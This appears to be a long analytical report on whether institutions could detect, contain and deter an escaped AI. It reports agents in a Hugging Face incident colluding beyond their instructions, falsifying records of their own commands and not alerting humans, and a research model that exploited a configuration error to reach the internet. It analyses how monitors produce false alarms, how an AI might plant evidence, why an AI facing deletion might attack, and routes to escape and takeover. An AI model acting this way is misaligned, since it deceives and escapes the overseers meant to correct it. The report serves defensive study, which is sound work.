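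It is better evidence that agents with a common problem will cooperate without being told to. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, usually after deciding they had little left to lose, and sometimes under pressure from other agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Training may partly explain this, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

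Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents had not faced a determined opponent until then, so the incident provides little evidence of how well they would organise under attack.

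The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the behaviour was.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Controlled experiments have compared teams with single agents more directly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

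The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents knew both goals, catching cases and saving money, and had to choose between them. Teams missed more cases to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3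 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a better team, and a team's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists described among human bystanders in 1968 and in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Across all five models, single agents led by 24 points, but the lead shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. The link was much weaker for the news task.

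Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

Diffusion of responsibility would make an AI organisation less competent, because no agent would check that the parts of a plan fitted together. It could also make the organisation more dangerous, since agents that would prevent a harm when working alone may let it happen in a team.

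*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients without abandoning the ones it displaced. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another.

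| Setting and score | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | – |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | – |
| Software deadline, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
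| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

In the fourth setting, with group orders and bookings, the single agent met a user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams were often passive. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the proportion that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT and Qwen models were also too aggressive, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The clinic's agents often failed to act on the information they needed even when they had it. In 80 percent of the cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team failed that patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

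This experiment resembles the defenders' position more than the attacker's. Ministries, companies and allied governments would each have agents with their own instructions, whereas an escaped AI with a single goal could put one copy in charge of the rest. Simple remedies worked here too. With clearer booking rules, the clinic teams outperformed the single agent, and adding a lead agent improved every team that shared a computing budget. Both sides could adopt such remedies, so today's poor teamwork is a weak reason to expect an AI to fail. The defenders may find adopting them harder, since several governments would first have to agree on whose agent leads.

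### What institutions do well and badly

People obey institutions without having to be persuaded each time. A bank freezes an account when a court orders it to, and soldiers follow lawful orders from commanders they have never met. A rogue AI would have to pay people, threaten them or deceive them, for example by posing as a lawful authority. Institutions also command physical force, such as the police, while an AI has to find a person or a machine to act for it.

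Institutions have a kind of redundancy that identical copies of an AI agent lack. Their thousands of offices have different staff, habits and equipment, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. This protection has weakened because many offices now rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

Institutions also preserve knowledge through laws, archives and experienced staff. What an AI agent learns on a job normally disappears when its run ends, unless it leaves a record. Agents in the Hugging Face incident did so. The one that started the message exchange passed its research to a successor with a larger budget, and a later group rediscovered the messages and adopted the signing system. Agents can evidently build a lasting store of knowledge within days, but theirs depended on files that the computer's owner could delete.

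Institutions are slow, compete with one another and divide information among departments, as in Bracken's story of RAND and the Soviet bombers. A company might hide a break-in to protect its share price, and a government might wait for its neighbours to respond so that it doesn't have to. AI tools could shorten some of these delays by finding relevant reports or drafting orders.

Some of the slowness of institutions is deliberate. Courts hear both sides, and generals need authorisation before they use force. If a government skipped these steps to keep up with an AI, it would make more mistakes, and people would have less reason to obey it. Institutions therefore can't match an AI's speed everywhere without weakening one of their main advantages.

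### Measure and countermeasure

How well each side is organised at the start of a contest matters less if one side learns faster, because a measure works only until the other side finds a countermeasure and puts it into use. In the Battle of the Atlantic, for example, each side gained and lost access to the other's messages as ciphers changed.

A simple model shows why the last step matters. Suppose an attacker needs *i* days to invent a new method and *f* days to field it, meaning to put it into use, while the defender needs *d* days to field an answer. If each side starts work only when the other's latest move takes effect, the attacker has a working method for a share of the time equal to

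*A* = *d* / (*i* + *f* + *d*).

If inventing a method, fielding it and countering it each take 20 days, the attacker is ahead a third of the time. An AI that invents methods instantly but still needs 20 days to field them is ahead half the time. If it can also field them instantly, it is always ahead. If the AI still needs 20 days to field its methods, a defender that cuts its own delay from 20 days to two reduces the AI's time ahead from half to 9 percent.

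An AI could deploy a method fastest in software. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, have warned that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Defenders can use AI to write fixes sooner, but a hospital, for example, remains exposed until someone installs them. The AI would also face delays if its attack depended on building factories or recruiting people.

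New methods also take time to spread among agents, though far less than in a government department. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent created a mailbox for messages, which nobody used. Another agent invented the same thing about five hours later, and the first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that. At least three agents worked out how to falsify the record of their own commands before a version from another agent spread, perhaps because it came with instructions.

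Thinking quickly does little for an agent that never tests whether conditions have changed. Ezaki and colleagues had one server fail and then recover, but left an out-of-date report listing it as unavailable. In one experiment, two models made 1,152 choices and never tried that server. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that it might recover, the share of agents that tried it ranged from about 1 to 99 percent, depending on the model and the layout of the report. Both models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so stronger models may explore more. But an AI in hiding would have an extra reason not to experiment, because a failed test could expose it.

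Institutions have the opposite problem, since they may know what to do long before they do it. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that models improve over months while institutions change over years, so a safeguard designed for today's models will come into force after newer ones have replaced them. They advise institutions to decide in advance how to respond to particular capabilities. If institutions did this for a rogue AI, they would get some of their slow decision-making done before the attack.

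### Would defenders have comparable AI?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how earlier technologies changed the balance between great powers. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, Ding (2024) writes that the standard explanation emphasises institutions that help a country monopolise innovation in new industries. Ding instead stresses diffusion, the spread of a technology with many uses, such as electricity, through the whole economy. The book's cases include Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, its loss of the lead to America and Germany in the second, and Japan's later challenge to American dominance. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book, Ding's central claim is that broad adoption, rather than dominance in a few leading industries, determines which nations rise.

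On this view, having the best AI in a few laboratories would do little for a country whose water companies and local governments couldn't use it. In an interview, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called China "still very much a fast follower", but a follower that spreads a technology widely can gain more from it than the inventor. His theory concerns economic growth over decades, so it can't settle who would win a contest that lasts weeks. It does suggest looking at the AI that ordinary institutions use, as well as the best AI they could obtain.

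The gap between leading and trailing models is easier to measure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. By December the lag was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

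The British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a slightly longer estimate in October 2026.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *T* months, a model *L* months behind trails by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*).

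| Doubling time | Factor at a lag of 3 months | Factor at a lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as in METR's original research | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 |

At the pace of AI progress METR first measured, defenders with open-weight models would be behind but still have comparable capabilities. If AI research sped up greatly, the same lag in months could leave them too far behind to compete.

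Many defenders can pay for the best public models, which are more capable than open-weight ones. But an AI that escaped from a laboratory might be more capable than any model on sale. OpenAI said the unreleased model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The laboratory would still have its own copy of an escaped model, but might consider it too risky to use. After the Hugging Face incident, even OpenAI's researchers had no access to the main model involved.

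Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. But they judged that they could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time available without AI. Institutions facing an escaped copy of the best available model may have to choose between a weaker AI that they trust and an equally capable one that might side with the escaped copy.

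## Could institutions detect, survive and answer an attack?

Good AI tools would help institutions only if people used them in time. Once an attack began, officials would have to notice it, work out who was responsible, stop it from spreading, keep essential services going and make the attacker stop. An early failure would make the later steps harder, since a government can't contain an AI it hasn't noticed or threaten an attacker it can't identify.

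### Warning

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers and governments disagree about which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control and what the early signs would be. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. People can also modify open-weight models and run them without any monitoring.

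Even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms if real attacks were rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, staff receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. Staff could perhaps investigate every alarm, but a government couldn't shut down data centres in response to each one.

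In principle, officials should order a shutdown when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *L* is the loss a shutdown would prevent and *C* is what the shutdown would cost. If it cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, they should act at anything above a 1 percent chance. Few officials would dare to, because everyone would see the cost and nobody would see the disaster they had avoided. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so waiting for near-certainty could be the costlier mistake.

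### Attribution and the Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials who know that an attack is under way may still not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND built around this problem. It takes two hours and requires no preparation. Four groups of 11 to 14 people played it over two months from spring 2025. They played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. All 11 players in the fourth group were current or former officials, but most players in the other three were analysts.

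In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and the agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate.

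In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. These responses would be hard to combine, so an AI trying to divide its opponents would have a strong reason to plant evidence against one of them.

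Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government lacked the means to do most of what they wanted.

| What players lacked | Why they wanted it |
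|---|---|
| A fast way to attribute an AI-enabled attack | The best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI conflicted |
| A way to shut down selected machines | Shutting down everything would do great harm, and private companies, some of them foreign, control the machines |
| A list of the most vulnerable infrastructure | They did not know what to disconnect first |
| Experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI | Most such people work for AI companies |
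| Secure communications | The AI had probably compromised ordinary networks |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | The existing systems might be beyond recovery |
| A back channel to China | Trust would take too long to build during the crisis |
| A way to counterattack the AI | Their own ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons |

In the two runs where players discussed public messages, they could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some wanted people to destroy machines that might be infected, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

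A game like this is good for revealing questions that officials would ask and can't yet answer. When a room full of experienced officials doesn't know how to shut down infected machines, that is fairly strong evidence of a gap in planning. But the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, or whether an AI could carry one out, because the attack was written into the script. All the players were on the American side, so nobody chose the AI's moves or tried to defeat the players' plans. The script also gave the players a confirmed culprit after a week, which a real government might not get. Smith and colleagues may give players some of the missing capabilities in later runs, which would at least show whether the players' advice changes.

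### Containment at the developer

An AI is much easier to stop while it still runs on its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company manages risk during research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and uses teams of its own models to test the barriers by trying to escape. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.

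OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself goes down, it stops the output too, so an AI couldn't keep itself running just by crashing the system. But those 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay:

total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident began to organise within hours. A faster off switch would have made little difference until somebody noticed the agents and decided to use it.

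In a more encouraging case in September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes an aspiration to have a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before each major training run. It acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

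These arrangements cover computers that OpenAI controls. They could not stop a copy that had already reached someone else's servers.

### Three extreme countermeasures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's extinction study, considers three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect, to stop an AI that had escaped and spread. He assumes that the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and may be able to function without human maintainers.

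The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A pulse induces a voltage in any conductor, roughly equal to the strength of the field multiplied by the conductor's length. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and the 500 volts would fall to 50. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may have especially good shielding, so the main targets could be among the buildings that survive best.

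A strong pulse also covers a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations,

with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. The pulses could do enormous damage to power grids and telecommunications, which people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the launches for a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the measure would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity, and an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first.

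A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt one.

| Target | What the United States would have to do | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Make nearly all the main backbone companies withdraw their routes at once | Most of these companies are probably foreign, and the AI might find routes through smaller networks |
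| Domain names, which computers translate into numerical addresses | Shut down the 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them American | Other servers keep copies that last about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Disable the largest exchange points and groups of undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and private and satellite links would remain |

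Targeting domain names would be the most practical option for the United States, since the other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. It might also be the least useful, because a capable AI may not need domain names the way people do. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic without cutting it off completely. Any of these shutdowns would interfere with banking, emergency services, industrial controls and military functions. They would also leave the AI running on the machines it had already infected, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

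The remaining measure is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers and adapt as the rogue AI fought back. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to win that its makers would lose control of it too, but strict safeguards could make it too weak. But it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computers. Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three measures but highly speculative, because nobody has built a tool for this purpose.

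He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. That is convincing for the case he chose, which is close to the worst possible one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which would do far less harm and might be enough against an AI that still depended on a few large sites. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His analysis is a strong argument for acting before an AI spreads and for agreeing in advance on joint action with other countries, since much of the difficulty comes from assuming that the United States acts alone and without preparation.

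### Endurance

If institutions could not stop an attack quickly, they would have to keep working while it continued. Suppose an attacker disables a share *a* of the working systems each day, and repair crews restore a share *r* of the broken ones. The share that works eventually settles at

*W* = *r* / (*a* + *r*).

If an attacker disables 10 percent of the working systems each day and crews restore 20 percent of the broken ones, the share still working settles at two-thirds. Halving the rate of damage or doubling the rate of repair raises it to 80 percent. Real systems depend on one another, so a few failures in the power grid could slow repairs everywhere else. Still, spare parts and practised repair crews may help as much as better security.

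OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that now is a good time to strengthen defences, because AI may briefly help people who fix software more than people who attack it. It calls this period a "defender's window". It calls on governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control, and to deal with old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI would profit from selling AI to defenders, but these problems exist regardless. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience and risk management to be core elements of national AI strategy.

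Better defences would also help against several kinds of attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that a society able to stop a superintelligent AI whenever it tried to do harm would also be protected from a hostile state, criminal or company using an obedient one. Even freely available AI would then no longer threaten humanity's survival. The argument is sound, but it assumes a defence that works against an opponent far more capable than any so far, and the post itself describes hardening as difficult.

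*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, makes the most developed case for resilience. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If governments believe the first to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, those that are behind may be tempted to attack while they still can.

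They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. An attacker would then gain less, and a country that fell behind would have less reason to panic. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It resembles Wohlstetter's answer to the problem of bomber bases, which was to ensure that enough of the force would survive a surprise attack.

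Rideout is a strategy for competition between states, and parts of it could make a rogue AI harder to stop. A data centre with its own power station and heavy protection would be hard for a foreign government to sabotage, but also hard for its own government to shut down if an AI had taken control of it. Engineers would need to include a way for authorised people to cut the power by hand, and to protect that switch from both foreign governments and the AI.

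### Can anyone disarm a nuclear-armed state?

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first attack to inflict terrible damage on the attacker. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage. As long as no one can do this, even a huge lead in wealth or technology may not be decisive.

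To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, cut them off from the leaders who give the orders, or intercept the missiles that survived. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained why they doubt that AI will make this possible soon. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such a disarming attack realistic. The table lists the present obstacles and how Pimpale thinks AI could overcome them.

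| What the attacker must do | Why it is hard today | How AI-assisted research might help |
|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and are so quiet that they sometimes collide | Satellites that detect wakes by radar or look up to 200 metres down with lasers; underwater drones that follow each submarine |
| Find every mobile launcher | Crews hide them in tunnels or under nets, move them at night and use decoys | The same radar satellites |
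| Destroy the silos | This takes almost a direct hit | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Prevent the order to retaliate | The United States has more than 150 warning and command systems, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse warnings; missiles that arrive within ten minutes |
| Intercept surviving missiles | They fly at 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
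| Be willing to attack | Leaders fear failure and would not accept millions of deaths | Precise low-yield weapons that might kill tens of thousands |

The hardest part is doing all of this at the same time and almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent,

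and on average three would survive. If missile defences stopped 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that none got through would rise to about 74 percent, which still leaves one chance in four of losing at least one city. In reality the chances would not be independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one missed submarine could mean a catastrophe.

An attacker also can't rehearse a cyberattack on another country's nuclear command, because a test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a response if its leaders were dead.

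Experts disagree about whether an attack must be perfect to be worthwhile. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long given some weight to limiting the damage, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, better AI could matter even if it never made a perfect attack possible.

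### The case from rapid AI progress

Pimpale's main argument is that much better AI could make stopping a missile cheaper than building one. During the Cold War, stopping one cost much more. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale argues that a country with much better AI could automate most of its engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. The leading country could then afford to intercept any missiles that survived its first strike.

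His example assumes a larger fall in cost than he forecasts. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile. His evidence from two rocket companies supports an even smaller cut. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so eliminating both would make their products only two or three times cheaper. He replies in part that bought components would become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Cheaper components would help, but workers would still have to build and launch everything.

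Speed could matter more than cost. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that if AI went from below human level to far above it within months, one country might improve faster than others could adapt, opening a temporary "window of vulnerability". A partial precedent is the US Navy, which was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, although never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

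This disagreement depends partly on whether rivals could see the change. They would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors, and would have years to respond with decoys, more launchers or sabotage of the leader's AI projects. But they might not notice if the leader began to extract much more information from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected. That makes better analysis the more worrying improvement, though it would mainly help the leader find weapons and would not help intercept them.

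A country could also react dangerously to a threat that never materialised. It might give junior officers authority to launch nuclear weapons, or let machines make more decisions. Horowitz (2026) argues that states that are more confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Better-protected submarines could therefore reduce the number of automated nuclear systems that a rogue AI might exploit.

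A rogue AI would find it even harder than a leading state would to disarm nuclear powers by force, because it would first need satellites, missiles and interceptors. But it might have less need to disarm them, because nuclear weapons threaten only an opponent that has something they can destroy.

### What retaliation could threaten

Nuclear deterrence works against a government because it has cities and citizens to protect and wants to stay in power. An AI might have no territory, population or single location. If it ran on servers in Virginia and Frankfurt, a nuclear response would destroy American and German cities. The AI might gain from a retaliatory strike if it had tricked one country into blaming another.

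It would probably still have something to lose. Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of succeeding in an attack, would gain *G* if it succeeded and lose *L* if it failed, and expects a future worth *V* if it doesn't attack. Attacking makes sense for it if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *V*.

With a 10 percent chance of success, a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, attacking has an expected value of 1, so the AI attacks if it has nothing to gain by waiting (*V* = 0). If institutions can raise the loss to 20, the expected value falls to −8 and the AI waits. But if it expects its developer to delete or retrain it soon, *V* might be −10, and it attacks despite the higher loss. Even a threat of severe punishment can therefore fail if the AI expects a bad outcome from waiting. Institutions might deter such an AI better by offering it an acceptable future than by increasing the threat.

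An AI's dependence on data centres gives institutions a way to raise *L*. They could cut the power, seize the chips or stop delivering spare parts, all without nuclear weapons. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* treats kill switches as this kind of leverage. The threat would be strongest against an AI that needed a great deal of computing power, and weak against one that could keep running on a few hidden machines. Carrying it out would also disrupt hospitals and banks, which use many of the same data centres, so an AI might doubt that a government would really do it.

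The AI would also have to understand the threat, believe it, and expect institutions not to carry it out if it complied. The AI in RAND's exercise never communicated, and the players complained that they did not know what it wanted. An AI that cared only about a distant goal might accept losing most of its copies as long as one survived to pursue it. In the formula, *L* would then be close to zero unless institutions could find every copy.

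Deterrence would be more like deterrence between states if an AI ruled through a government or had taken over a country. It would then have factories, power stations and perhaps an army in known places, which other states could threaten. The AI would have more to lose as it acquired more of what it needed to rule.

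## Could an AI gain power from inside institutions instead of defeating them?

Net assessment compares the two sides' resources, so an assessor has to know which side would control each resource. This becomes unclear when institutions depend on the AI they may have to fight. For example, an army owns its trucks, but if the AI decides where they go, the army can't count on them in a conflict with that AI.

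Suppose institutions have resources worth *R*, the AI has *A* of its own, and a share *d* of the institutions' resources can't operate without the AI. If the AI stops working for them, the comparison changes from *R* against *A* to

(1 − *d*)*R* against *A*.

If the AI can also use those resources itself, the comparison becomes

(1 − *d*)*R* against *A* + *dR*.

With *R* = 100, *A* = 5 and *d* = 40 percent, institutions lead by 20 to 1 at first, but only by 60 to 45 if the AI takes over everything that depends on it. These totals are crude, like the US Army's old weapon scores. The AI might gain less than 40, since controlling an army's payroll would let it stop the soldiers' wages without gaining their loyalty. Institutions could also lose more than 40, because the remaining 60 might be useless without the missing part.

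### How far armies already rely on AI

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, about 3 million military and civilian staff had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and more than 2 million people used it in a single week that month (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A Pentagon task force is building AI into the work of combat units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force*).

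These figures show how widely people use AI, but not whether they could manage without it. An officer who drafts memos with a chatbot could go back to writing them unaided, and none of the figures implies that AI commands troops. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how officials use the platform to write reports for the legislature that supervises them. An AI that writes such reports affects what legislators learn, even if nobody intends it to.

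### Delegating until nobody can manage without AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI plotting against them. They say economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Wages, for example, have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

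AI could gradually weaken institutions' need for people. Companies that keep people closely involved in decisions would lose business to faster competitors that don't. Workers would stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make the next round of automation easier to justify. As AI produces more of the economy's output, governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from ordinary taxpayers. Eventually, politicians may still hold office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

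Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so can listen less to their citizens. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a government with an independent income doesn't have to stop serving its people. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions and, unlike a fully automated state, still needed its citizens as officials and soldiers.

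Depending on AI is also different from losing control of it. People depend on electricity, but they can still change who runs the grid and by what rules. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they lose it permanently. Influence could be low during an emergency and recover afterwards, so only the probability of permanent loss measures disempowerment in their sense.

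*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) proposes a way to track the decline. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The model has three variables: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

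A committee of five that decides by majority vote illustrates two of the ways AI can change these variables. The committee can abolish human seats, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement, or give seats to AI systems, which they call AI enfranchisement.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Entirely human | Entirely AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
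| Three humans, after two seats disappear | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three humans and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two humans and three AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

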